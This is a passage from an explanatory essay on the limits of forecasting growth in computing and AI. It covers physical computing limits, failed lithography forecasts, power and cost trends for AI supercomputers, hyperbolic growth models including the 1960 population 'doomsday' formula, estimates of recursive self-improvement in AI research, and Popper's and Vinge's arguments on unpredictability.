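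Later models have made that particular curve look wrong. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the fit implied that horizons would level off at about twice their June 2025 value. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of 214 minutes, which would put the ceiling at around seven hours or less. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reports that METR's chart ended in May 2026 with Claude Mythos. METR put that model at 16 hours or more. METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime and considers values above 16 hours unreliable, but these facts don't easily explain such a large difference. The estimated ceiling was too low, which is the direction of error Modis warned about. A slowdown may still come, but at a higher level than this fit implied.

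### Limits set by physics

If the curve does not reveal its ceiling, physics might. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculated the most that a computer weighing one kilogram could do. Each step of a calculation moves some physical system from one state to a distinguishably different one, and quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for that, which shortens as the energy increases. A system with energy E can perform at most

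2E / (πħ) operations per second

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, a fixed number that sets the scale of quantum effects. Converting a whole kilogram of matter to energy (E = mc²) gives about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the energy among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each then runs more slowly.

Lloyd's computer is only theoretical. Its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion at a billion degrees, and removing its errors alone would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. He also considered a computer made of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus, and estimated its limit at about 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

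The computers of 2000 performed about 10¹⁰ operations per second, about 40 orders of magnitude below the ultimate limit. Lloyd calculated that Moore's law would close that gap in 250 years, though he thought it highly unlikely that the trend would last that long. At one doubling every two years, computers would reach the limit for ordinary matter around 2200. Mistakes in the physics would change these dates surprisingly little. If Lloyd's limit were wrong by a factor of a thousand, the date would move by only 20 years.

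Cosmology sets a still more distant limit. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so distant matter is moving permanently out of reach and any civilisation can collect only a finite amount of energy. Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), estimated this amount at about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules. They divided it by the minimum energy needed to process one bit at the lowest temperature such a universe allows, and found that at most 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits could ever be processed in the future. They concluded that Moore's law cannot continue for more than 600 years.

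That figure matches a simple calculation. Going from a single bit to 10¹²⁰ takes about 400 doublings, or 600 years at eighteen months per doubling. Starting from today's computing power would give an earlier date, so 600 years is a generous upper bound.

These results prove that exponential growth in computing must end, but not whether it will end in 2030 or 2130. Even if one limit is centuries away, growth could reach others sooner.

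### Forecasts of the end of Moore's law

The nearest physical limit for most of the history of chips has been the width of the lines that makers can print on them. In optical lithography, the usual printing method, a machine shines light through a patterned template onto a light-sensitive coating. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, studied why experts had repeatedly forecast the end of this technology since 1977. They used a standard formula from optics:

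narrowest line = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and k depends mainly on the quality of the lens and the chemistry of the coating. In the late 1970s, experts took k to be 1, the aperture to be at most about 0.167, and the shortest practical wavelength to be 0.24 microns (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre). These values give a limit of 0.24/0.167, or about 1.44 microns.

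The aperture figure of about 0.167 came from chip makers' requirement that lines stay in focus over a distance three times their width. A larger lens prints finer lines but shortens that distance. Manufacturers later learned to work with a shallower focus, and lens makers built lenses that experts had thought inconceivably large. New coatings and more skilled users lowered k to 0.8 in factories and below 0.5 in laboratories. By 1994 experts put the limit at about 0.2 microns and expected another technology to take over within three or four years.

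They were wrong again. Optical lithography went on to produce chips of the "14-nanometre" generation, according to an article on the chip-industry site SemiWiki. Another SemiWiki article puts the actual length of the gates, the parts that switch a transistor on and off, at about 34 nanometres. That is still only 0.034 microns, about a fortieth of the limit forecast in the 1970s and a sixth of the one forecast in 1994. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* cites another declaration, from 1986, that the technology was dead, and notes that the industry was still using it almost twenty years after Henderson's paper.

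The optics formula was correct throughout, but the experts wrongly treated the current state of lenses, coatings and factory practice as permanent. The mistake was expensive. IBM alone had invested more than a billion dollars in X-ray lithography, one of the expected successors to optical lithography.

Henderson chose this technology because it had outlived its forecasts. Her other examples, such as home iceboxes and gas lighting, which improved dramatically when electric competitors appeared, are surprises of the same kind. A fair estimate of how often such forecasts fail would also have to count the technologies that stopped improving when predicted. The record shows that a limit derived from physics can be badly wrong, but it does not establish that such limits usually are.

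The best-known recent forecast came from the Semiconductor Industry Association. Its 2015 roadmap predicted that transistors would stop shrinking by 2021 because making silicon transistors smaller would no longer be worth the money, according to MIT Technology Review's *Chip Makers Admit Transistors Are About to Stop Shrinking* (2016). The forecast covered only six years, and the industry had access to its own engineering plans. Yet the roadmap's projections for gate length were noticeably more pessimistic than those in the 2013 edition, as SemiWiki points out.

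The forecast was also narrower than the headlines suggested. Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016) reported that manufacturers could probably still fit more transistors on a chip by stacking them in layers. Moore's law concerns the number of transistors on a chip, so it could continue even after the shrinking that had driven it stopped.

Computing power kept growing after 2021. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that performance per chip in the leading AI supercomputers rose by a factor of 1.6 a year from 2019 to 2025. Some of this gain came from buying the best chips instead of average ones, since AI chips in general improved by a factor of about 1.4 a year on the same kind of arithmetic. But anyone who read the roadmap as a forecast that computing would stop improving would have been wrong within a few years.

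### Electric power and money

Better chips account for only about half of the recent growth in AI supercomputer performance, measured on a logarithmic scale, and the rest came from using more chips. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, doubling every nine months. The number of chips in a leading system rose by a factor of 1.6 a year, its hardware cost by 1.9 and its power demand by 2.0. In March 2025 the leading system was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips.

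Pilz and colleagues extended these trends to June 2030, when the leading system would need two million chips. The last two rows of the table continue the same growth rates for ten years past their forecast.

| Date | Hardware cost | Power needed |
|--|--|--|
| March 2025 (Colossus) | $7 billion | 300 megawatts |
| 2030 | $200 billion | 9 gigawatts |
| 2035 | $5 trillion | 290 gigawatts |
| 2040 | $120 trillion | 9,200 gigawatts |

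"Trends in AI Supercomputers" judged the chips and money its projection required for 2030 to be attainable, but doubted that anyone could supply one site with 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. No known industrial facility uses that much power, and permits, scarce equipment and local opposition could all delay the supply. Companies might avoid this limit by training one AI model across several sites, as Google DeepMind and OpenAI had reportedly already done. The paper added that investment would continue only if AI applications earned enough to justify it.

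So far the trend has held. Doubling every year would have brought the leading system's power demand to about 850 megawatts by September 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put the largest operating site, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts that month, although a data centre's capacity is not quite the same as one supercomputer's demand. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon also planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

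The projection in the row for 2040 cannot come true, because one computer would cost about as much as the world economy produces in a year and use more than twice the electricity the world now generates. The trends in cost and power must therefore break before then. The data show no sign of this break, since both trends look like straight lines on a logarithmic scale. Knowledge from outside the curve gives a latest date for the break that is close enough to matter, which Lloyd's physics could not. It gives no earliest date, because a shortage of electricity or a loss of confidence among investors could break the trend at any time.

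Growth would continue after such a break, but more slowly. Pilz and colleagues found that performance per watt improved by a factor of 1.34 a year. Dividing the growth in performance by the growth in hardware cost gives a similar factor for performance per dollar, about 1.3 a year. If budgets and power supplies stopped rising but chips kept improving at that pace, the leading system's performance would double about every two and a half years instead of every nine months.

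At the present rate, performance would grow about 9,500 times in ten years, and at the slower rate about 17 times. A forecaster who cannot tell whether the slowdown will come in 2028 or 2038 is therefore uncertain about the performance of the leading system in 2038 by a factor of about 550. By comparison, the earlier worked example, which assumed a stable trend, gave a ten-year range of a factor of 5 either way. For the largest AI systems, uncertainty about when growth in spending and power will end probably matters much more than ordinary noise.

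### Does a new technology take over?

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil disputes forecasts based on the limits of a single technology. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he traced how much computing power a given sum of money bought through the twentieth century. Electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, then to vacuum tubes, separate transistors and finally integrated circuits. As each technology approached its limits, the pressure to replace it grew, and its successor continued the trend. On this view, the ceiling of today's chips is real but matters little to the long-run curve.

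Modis agrees that S-curves follow one another, and he gives a rule for the smoothest succession, in which the new process is 3% complete when the old one is about 90% complete. But he also observes that a large S-curve can break down into a cascade of smaller ones, so a series of technologies, each replacing the last, may be climbing towards a common ceiling. For Modis, logistic growth is growth in competition for a limited resource, and the resource stays limited when new competitors replace old ones. Kurzweil's history shows that computing got past several small ceilings, which is as consistent with a larger ceiling above them as with none.

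Ge and colleagues give a mathematical version of this possibility. They treat overall capability as the product of several technologies, each following its own S-curve and levelling off at a different time. The product grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each technology levels off, and stops growing after the last one does. They applied the model to AI using two technologies, the basic language model and its training in step-by-step reasoning, and estimated turning points of November 2024 and June 2026. Further exponential growth would need another breakthrough. However, the model assumes a fixed list of technologies, while Kurzweil claims that the list keeps getting longer.

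The five technologies provide only four replacements, far too few to establish whether growth is slowing. The overall curve stays exponential if each technology multiplies the computing power a dollar buys by a similar factor and the replacements come at similar intervals, but it bends towards a ceiling if the factors shrink or the intervals lengthen. The boundaries between technologies are also debatable. Optical lithography changed its lenses, coatings and light sources, so a historian could count it as one technology or as several. Modis insists that an S-curve needs a well-defined "species", and anyone who can choose the definition in hindsight can make almost any history fit.

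A better test would fix the measure in advance as computing power per dollar, since total computing power can keep rising simply because companies spend more. On Kurzweil's account, this measure should return to its old growth rate after each technology reaches its limits. If Modis's timing rule holds, the successor should already be in small-scale use when the old technology slows. A long slowdown with no such successor would be strong evidence against Kurzweil's account. A return to the old rate through a new kind of hardware would show that any ceiling is still some way off.

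Recent figures slightly support Modis's view. The work of Pilz and colleagues implies that performance per dollar grew about 30% a year, well below the 60% a year that the Princeton post gave for computing power over several decades. The two figures measure slightly different things, and the recent one covers only six years, during which strong demand may have kept chip prices high. Falling prices could raise the growth rate again without any new technology, so a convincing test would also need to separate the cost of making chips from the profit on selling them.

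## Whether the growth formula itself contains a last date

A ceiling makes a growth curve level off, but some writers expect the curve to steepen until it is almost vertical, and they place the limit of prediction at that point. Only some growth formulas have such a point, and the exponential is not one of them.

### Every point on an exponential looks alike

Kurzweil wrote that exponential growth starts almost unnoticed, but "beyond the knee of the curve it turns explosive and profoundly transformative". In *singularity is near* (2005), a blogger quoted this passage and replied that exponential curves have no knees. The formula shows why. If a quantity N doubles every T years, then s years after any time t it will be

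N(t + s) = N(t) × 2^(s/T)

The multiplier depends on s and T but not on t, so it is the same for the twenty years after 1970 as for the twenty years after 2000. The apparent bend comes only from the range of the chart. With a doubling time of two years, the last ten years of any thirty-year chart contain 97% of the growth.

Technology writer Kevin Kelly takes the argument further in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He reproduces a series of plots by Philip Winston, and the first shows a curve going vertical in thirty years. When Winston extends the chart by ten years, the old vertical stretch becomes part of the flat section and a new vertical stretch appears at the right edge. Kelly concludes that the singularity is "always near" for anyone living through exponential growth, which makes its date meaningless.

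Kelly also criticises a chart of Kurzweil's on which major events follow one another ever faster. He thinks Benjamin Franklin could have drawn a similar chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was due that year. He has a point, because a logarithmic scale that counts years back from the present always leads the eye to "now". But his argument doesn't cover the case where the gaps between events really do shrink in proportion to the time left before some fixed date. In that case, growth is faster than exponential and the date is real.

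In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) answered that his metaphor refers to the event horizon of a black hole, not to a point of infinity, and that seeing past the horizon is difficult but not impossible. On that reading, the date has to come from something other than the growth curve, such as an estimate of when machines will match the human brain.

### Growth that reaches infinity on a date

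Growth can have a last date if its percentage rate rises as the quantity gets larger. A simple formula for this is

dx/dt = a × x^(1+ε)

Here dx/dt is the speed at which x grows, a sets the pace, and ε measures how much growth speeds up as x increases. Dividing dx/dt by x gives the percentage growth rate, a × x^ε. If ε is 0, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If ε is 0.1, the rate doubles each time x grows about a thousandfold.

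Starting from x = 1, the solution for any ε above zero is

x(t) = 1 / (1 − aεt)^(1/ε)

The bracket shrinks to zero at t = 1/(aε), where x becomes infinite. The table shows three cases with a = 0.5.

| Years | ε = 0 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|--|--|--|--|
| 5 | 12 | 14 | 18 |
| 10 | 148 | 315 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 1,800 | 12,000 | 1 million |
| 20 | 22,000 | 1 million | infinite |
| 40 | 490 million | infinite | no value |

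After ten years, the exponential and the curve that diverges in year 40 differ by a factor of 2.1. Yearly shocks of 20%, as in the earlier worked example, would typically add up to a factor of about 1.9 by then. Even a forecaster who knew *a* exactly could barely tell from ten years of data whether growth diverges thirty years later or never does.

The time left before the formula reaches infinity equals 1 divided by the product of ε and the current growth rate. Halving the estimate of ε therefore doubles the time left. If the margin of error on ε includes zero, the formula may never reach infinity.

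Doubling times show more directly how infinite growth can fit into a finite time. Suppose the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then fit into

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

This is the case ε = 1. With ε at 0.1, each doubling takes 93% as long as the one before, and the total time is still finite. But faster doublings don't always give a finite total. If they take 2 years, then 2/2, 2/3, 2/4 and so on, the total time has no limit. The quantity eventually outgrows every exponential but stays finite on every date.

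### Why computing might grow this way

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) discusses a reason to expect the four-year pattern, quoting a short version by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The argument is that computing speed doubles every two years because each doubling takes engineers two years of work. Once equally capable machines do the research, the first doubling still takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so they finish the next two years' work in one calendar year, and the next in six months.

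Hutter writes that if the argument is valid, Moore's law in a sense "predicts its own break-down". By this he means an enormous acceleration, not the slowdown that people usually expect. The law would still hold in machine time, with one doubling every two years, and would break down only in human time.

The schedule soon becomes unrealistic. After ten doublings, only 1.4 days of the four years remain. After twenty, the machines are a million times faster than at the start, and the next doubling, including building the new chips, must take one minute. The argument omits the time needed for factories and experiments, which faster thinking does not remove.

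It also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought. If each doubling took twice as much thought as the last, the extra work would exactly cancel the extra speed, and computing would keep doubling every two calendar years. Whether a last date exists thus depends on how fast the researchers improve compared with how fast their problems get harder.

Hutter doesn't expect a literal infinity, which the laws of physics probably rule out. He thinks today's computers are so far below the physical limits that the acceleration could still transform the world, although engineering difficulties might stop it earlier. The result might then resemble the transitions described by the economist Robin Hanson. In Hanson's account, the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming and every 900 years in the agricultural era, and has doubled every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution.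 Each era had its own roughly steady doubling time, so another such transition would lead to faster exponential growth, which has no last date.

### Felten's objections

Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten doubts that the growth rate will ever become infinite. In CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, he wrote that he knew of no theoretical basis for expecting it to, that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially, and that even "ordinary" faster-than-exponential growth does not reach infinity.

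The AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed the historical claim in a comment on the post. He pointed out that human population once grew by 0.001% a year, then by 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. Christiano agreed that growth rates cannot keep rising forever, but asked whether they could still reach 10% or 100% a year, which he thought most people would count as a singularity.

Felten's second objection is that the feedback loop may have diminishing returns. In a follow-up post for CITP, he observed that for more than thirty years the computing power behind chess programs grew exponentially and their algorithms improved at a similar pace, yet the programs' ratings rose in almost a straight line. If designing machines is like playing chess, a far more intelligent designer produces only a slightly better design. Felten assumed that intelligence improves at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, in which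 case it would grow roughly as T × log T over a time T, barely faster than a straight line. He found such diminishing returns very plausible but said that nobody could know for sure.

Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess skill, are based on the chance of winning. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win 64% of the time, which is odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor. A steady rise in rating is therefore exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Because the same record looks linear or exponential depending on the scale, the chess evidence cannot settle whether machine intelligence would explode. Settling that would require measuring how much a better machine speeds up the next improvement.

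### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

Human population makes a good test case because it did grow faster than exponentially, and three researchers published the date of its infinity. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in the journal *Science*. They reasoned that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might develop better technology and grow faster as a result. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population covering nearly two thousand years, and obtained

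N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the calendar year. In the notation used above, ε is about 1. The doubling time is roughly half the time left, so each halving of the time left doubles the population. They gave the date a margin of 5.5 years either way. The exact day was a joke, according to Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The forecast was also conditional. Time magazine reported in 1960 that it assumed no large-scale disaster and an unlimited food supply.

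The formula did well for about the first half of the period leading up to the date when it predicts an infinite population. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that it was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections. In 1987 Umpleby published an update in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

Later accounts disagree about when the data diverged from the formula. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the visible divergence to the late 1970s. IBTimes UK puts it around 1993, yet Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has population still ahead of the formula in 1994. Yakovenko finds that the divergence came after 2000.

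Growth rates help to explain the disagreement. According to *Models of the World human population growth* (2009), population growth peaked at about 2.1% a year in 1962 and then declined. The formula required only 1.5% that year, so population moved ahead of it. But the required rate kept rising and passed 2.1% around 1980. From then on at the latest, actual growth was too slow to match the formula, although the earlier lead kept population close to the curve for another decade or more. A forecaster who watched only the total would have noticed the problem about thirty years after the growth rate peaked.

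For the middle of 2023, the formula gave about 54 billion people, while the actual number was 8.06 billion. UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) reported that the date had passed and described the model as exponential, but exponential growth could not have produced the date.

The feedback that had made larger populations grow faster stopped working because the birth rate fell to slightly less than half its 1960 level, not because population ran out of room. No one could have predicted from past population totals how many children people would later choose to have.

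The date was also less certain than the 5.5-year margin suggested, because that margin assumed the formula was right and measured only the scatter of the data around it. Yakovenko describes an analysis by Johansen and Sornette, who used data up to 2000 and tried three dates for the infinity. The exponent was 0.88 for 2030, 1.01 for 2040, and 1.14 for 2050, compared with von Foerster's 0.99. *End of the world in 2026?* finds that a date around 2100 also fits reasonably well, with an exponent of 1.17.

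Von Foerster and his co-authors claimed that Charlemagne, given the formula and the evidence of his time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years. Yakovenko's reconstruction makes that doubtful. He fits population up to 1700 with a curve that reaches infinity in 3130. Growth then accelerated, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The curve for 1700 to 2000 reaches infinity in 2030, eleven centuries earlier.

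*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives von Foerster's formula from a more general growth equation by assuming that the feedback is weak. That approximation fails as the population becomes large, so the derivation is no longer valid where the formula reaches infinity.

Yakovenko replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. This is another extrapolation from a fitted curve and deserves similar caution. In 2023, seven years before the predicted peak, the population was already within about 2% of it.

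The simplest version of the formula, with an exponent of exactly 1, gives a negative number of people for dates after its infinity. Demographers can still forecast the population of 2027 quite accurately from the number of people now alive and recent birth and death rates. The infinity marked a failure of the formula, which had stopped working decades earlier. A predicted infinity can coincide with a real limit on foresight only if something else causes that limit, such as the arrival of minds that people cannot anticipate.

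### Is the loop closing in AI research?

AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, so Yudkowsky's argument has become partly measurable. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model a feedback loop in which more efficient algorithms produce more capable models, which help researchers find further improvements. Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less compute to train a model of a given ability.

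The course of growth depends on how much the speed of further improvement rises when efficiency rises by 1%, with the number of researchers and the supply of compute fixed. If the speed rises by exactly 1%, growth is exponential. If it rises by less, growth gradually fizzles out. If it rises by more, progress accelerates without extra people or chips, which Cunningham and colleagues call "self-sustaining acceleration". This percentage corresponds to 1 + ε in the earlier formula. If it stays above 1 by a fixed amount, the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, but the value can change as research proceeds.

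They calculate the strength of the loop by multiplying three numbers, and acceleration sustains itself only if the product exceeds 1. The first number is the return to research. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, which gives a return of 1. The second is the effect of efficiency on capability. Each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks. The third is how much each extra point increases effective research effort. Nobody has measured this directly, but it must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the product to exceed 1.

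Their rough estimate is a 9% productivity gain per point. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high and conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

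Other estimates that they cite give quite different answers. The table repeats their calculation with two of these, leaving everything else unchanged.

| Productivity gain from AI | Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Strength of the loop |
|--|--|--|
| 4 times | 3 times | 0.6 |
| 2 times, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers | 3 times | 0.3 |
| 4 times | 10 times, a higher estimate covering all stages of development | 1.2 |

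The last row is above the threshold. An average of 9% could also hide a recent increase. If the first eight points had each added 3% and the last eight 15%, the total gain would still be nearly fourfold, but the loop would now be at the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

The use of AI in research is rising quickly, by the laboratories' own measurements. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared research decisions by Claude with those by human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute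 used for internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months.

These figures come from companies reporting on their own products, and none of them measures the 15%. More code does not necessarily mean a proportional increase in research progress, and a hundredfold rise could start from a tiny share. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI cannot yet fully design and develop its own successor: "We are not there yet". But a loop could become self-sustaining while people still do much of the work, so this does not settle the question either.

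The change would not show immediately in the pace of progress either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the one used for epidemics, which compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. When this number is above 1, small improvements build on one another from one generation of models to the next. AI development could pass that point before any acceleration was visible, or progress rapidly without ever reaching it.

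If the loop became self-sustaining, with efficiency initially tripling every year without extra people or chips, the formula would reach infinity in nine years for an ε of 0.1 and in eighteen for an ε of 0.05. We cannot tell from present estimates whether ε is above zero.

Cunningham and colleagues also explain why ε might not stay constant. AI is likely to improve some parts of model training much more than others. If two parts each use half the compute and AI improves only one, the total saving can never exceed half. Progress would accelerate for a while, then slow long before the date in the formula, as the unimproved part came to use most of the compute.

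## Discoveries not yet made and minds smarter than the forecaster's

Even a perfect forecast of computing power would leave open what people, or machines, will do with it. In 1998 the futurist Alexander Chislenko wrote that if engineers could already model the intelligence of a small insect, and had a million times more speed and memory in forty years, they would get only a lot of very fast insects. Anything better would need better design methods. Vinge described such a future in "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware. A millionfold gain in hardware, or about twenty doublings, would then bring only twenty equal steps of improvement in software. Vinge did not claim that his rule was true. But hardware could follow the same curve for decades whether or not the rule held, so the curve can't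 be used to predict how much software will improve.

### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a general argument for a limit of this kind in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was attacking historicism, the belief that history follows laws of development that scholars can use to predict its course. The steps of his argument are roughly as follows.

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
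2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no theory of history can make predictions as theoretical physics does, and historicism fails.

The first premise is hard to deny. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and less than seven years later the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. A historian in 1930 who knew everything then known about politics and economics could still have failed to foresee the discovery of fission.

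The second premise rests on logic. Predicting the content of a discovery would require knowing it already, and people cannot know today what they will first learn tomorrow. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated this in *After Virtue* (1981) with someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel. When a listener asks what a wheel is, the forecaster explains the rim and the axle, and in doing so invents the wheel himself, so he can no longer predict its invention. Popper thought the same limit applied to calculating machines, which cannot predict their own future results before producing them.

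### What Popper's argument leaves open

The wheel is a convenient example because anyone who can describe a wheel has nearly invented it. Describing a cure for malaria is easy, but it does little to help anyone find one. A forecaster can therefore often say what an invention will do without knowing how it will work. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel published in 1914, long before anyone knew about fission.

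Wells's success is weak evidence that such forecasts are reliable, because writers have imagined many inventions that never arrived. The psychologist Steven Pinker made this point about the singularity in 2008, listing domed cities, jet-pack commuting and nuclear-powered cars among the promises of his childhood. People can imagine what a future discovery might do, but predicting which of the things they imagine will become possible is much harder.

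Rates of progress are easier to predict than Popper's second premise suggests. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts used no information about the inventions that would bring costs down, yet the forecast errors were fairly regular. The second premise is therefore false if it means that nothing about the growth of knowledge can be predicted. It does hold for the content of discoveries, but Popper's conclusion then applies only to the parts of history that depend on that content.

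Forecasters can also predict some limits. Popper himself observed that a law of nature can be restated as a prohibition, such as that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine. A forecaster who trusts the law can predict that nobody will ever build one. But such a forecast is only as reliable as the science behind it. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin did not know about nuclear energy, so he calculated that the Sun could have shone for only some tens of millions of years.

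Popper explicitly allowed conditional forecasts, which state what will happen if certain conditions hold. An economist can predict that people will use more computing if its price falls sharply, without knowing what they will use it for. Popper also distinguished laws from trends. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it, and he warned that a trend that had lasted centuries could change within a decade.

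Perone's *The same old historicism, now on AI* (2017) applies Popper's criticism to Kurzweil's exponential laws. Perone objects to futurists' claim that their predictions are scientific, not to the predictions themselves. The criticism is fair when a writer treats a growth curve as a law that guarantees a particular outcome, but it does not apply to a forecast that has a tested margin of error and states its assumptions.

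How far ahead a forecaster can see, which Popper's argument leaves unspecified, depends in practice on how long a discovery takes to change the world. If that usually takes twenty years, most of the discoveries that will matter in the next ten have already been made, and a careful forecaster can look for them. If the delay shrinks to two years, the forecaster can foresee much less of the coming decade. Sandberg, commenting on Vinge's essay in 1998, noted that the time between a technology's development and its spread seemed to be getting shorter. A machine that made discoveries and put them to use faster would shorten the delay further, even if its discoveries were no stranger than those of human scientists.

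### The event horizon thesis

Vinge's argument adds a mind that people may be unable to follow. LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, describes the event horizon thesis as the claim that superintelligence will have alien and unpredictable results that differ in kind from those of other technologies. It gives the argument that anyone who could always predict what a superintelligence would do could do the same, and so would be a superintelligence too. A person who is not a superintelligence therefore cannot always predict what one will do.

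The argument is valid, but it shows only that nobody can always predict the machine, so at least some of its actions will surprise people. It does not show that all of them will. A beginner can predict a grandmaster's move when only one move is legal, and anybody can predict perfect play at noughts and crosses. The argument also allows a person to predict the machine by running a second copy of it, although the prediction would then come from the copy's reasoning rather than the person's.

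Yudkowsky (2007) separates a more defensible version of the thesis from a stronger one. He divides writing about the singularity into three schools, each with a core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|--|--|--|
| Accelerating Change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. |
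| Event Horizon | Minds smarter than humans will make the future different in kind, and stranger than most science fiction. | Predicting a superhuman mind takes a mind at least as smart, so the future after its arrival is absolutely unpredictable. |
| Intelligence Explosion | Minds that improve their own intelligence create a feedback loop. | The loop rapidly produces minds far beyond the human level before it reaches physical limits. |

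The core claims support each other, but the strong claims tend to conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. That person is trying to outguess a smarter mind, which is impossible under the event horizon thesis. They also assume that progress will continue at its old pace, but an intelligence explosion would speed it up.

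### Unknown moves and an expected win

Yudkowsky illustrates the strong claim with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. A person would have to play at Deep Blue's level to know where it will move. But the example also shows that the strong claim goes too far, because a weak player can be almost certain that Deep Blue will win.

A player rated 800 Elo points above an opponent is favored to win by about 100 to 1. Even if the weaker player could guess each of the stronger player's moves correctly half the time, which is generous, the chance of guessing forty in a row would be less than one in a trillion. The weaker player can hardly ever predict the course of the game but can predict the result with about 99% confidence.

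Yudkowsky uses the term Vingean uncertainty for the state of a forecaster who does not know what a more capable agent will do but may know a good deal about what its actions will achieve. In essays written in 2008, he used a thought experiment to show where that knowledge comes from. A weaker player facing a champion writes down honest probabilities for each of the champion's possible moves, and a machine then plays by picking moves at random according to those probabilities. The weaker player is exactly as uncertain about each of the machine's moves as about the champion's. Yet the machine will play far worse, because it will soon pick a blunder that the weaker player could not rule out. The weaker player's confidence that the champion will win therefore comes from knowing what the champion is trying to do and how good the champion is at it.

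Both kinds of knowledge are harder to get outside chess. The rules of chess set the goal, so a spectator knows that Deep Blue is trying to win. A superintelligence's goals may be harder to know, so LessWrong makes only a conditional forecast that if people can predict those goals, they can predict that it will probably achieve them, even without knowing how. The goal must also be achievable, and there must be no equally capable opponent in the way, because a spectator can't predict the moves or the winner when two equally strong champions meet.

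A correct forecast of the result may also leave out most of what people want to know. Predicting that Deep Blue will win a chess game gives almost no information about where the pieces will stand at the end. Similarly, people who ask about life after superintelligence arrives usually want to know what that world will look like, including what will happen to humans. Transpolitica argues that people can expect profound change without being able to say what a superintelligence's ideas will be. That view is consistent, but it is a forecast of only the size of the change.

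### Bostrom's three claims

For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* in 1998, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to criticise Vinge's idea. Thirteen of them wrote comments, Vinge replied, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians' email list.

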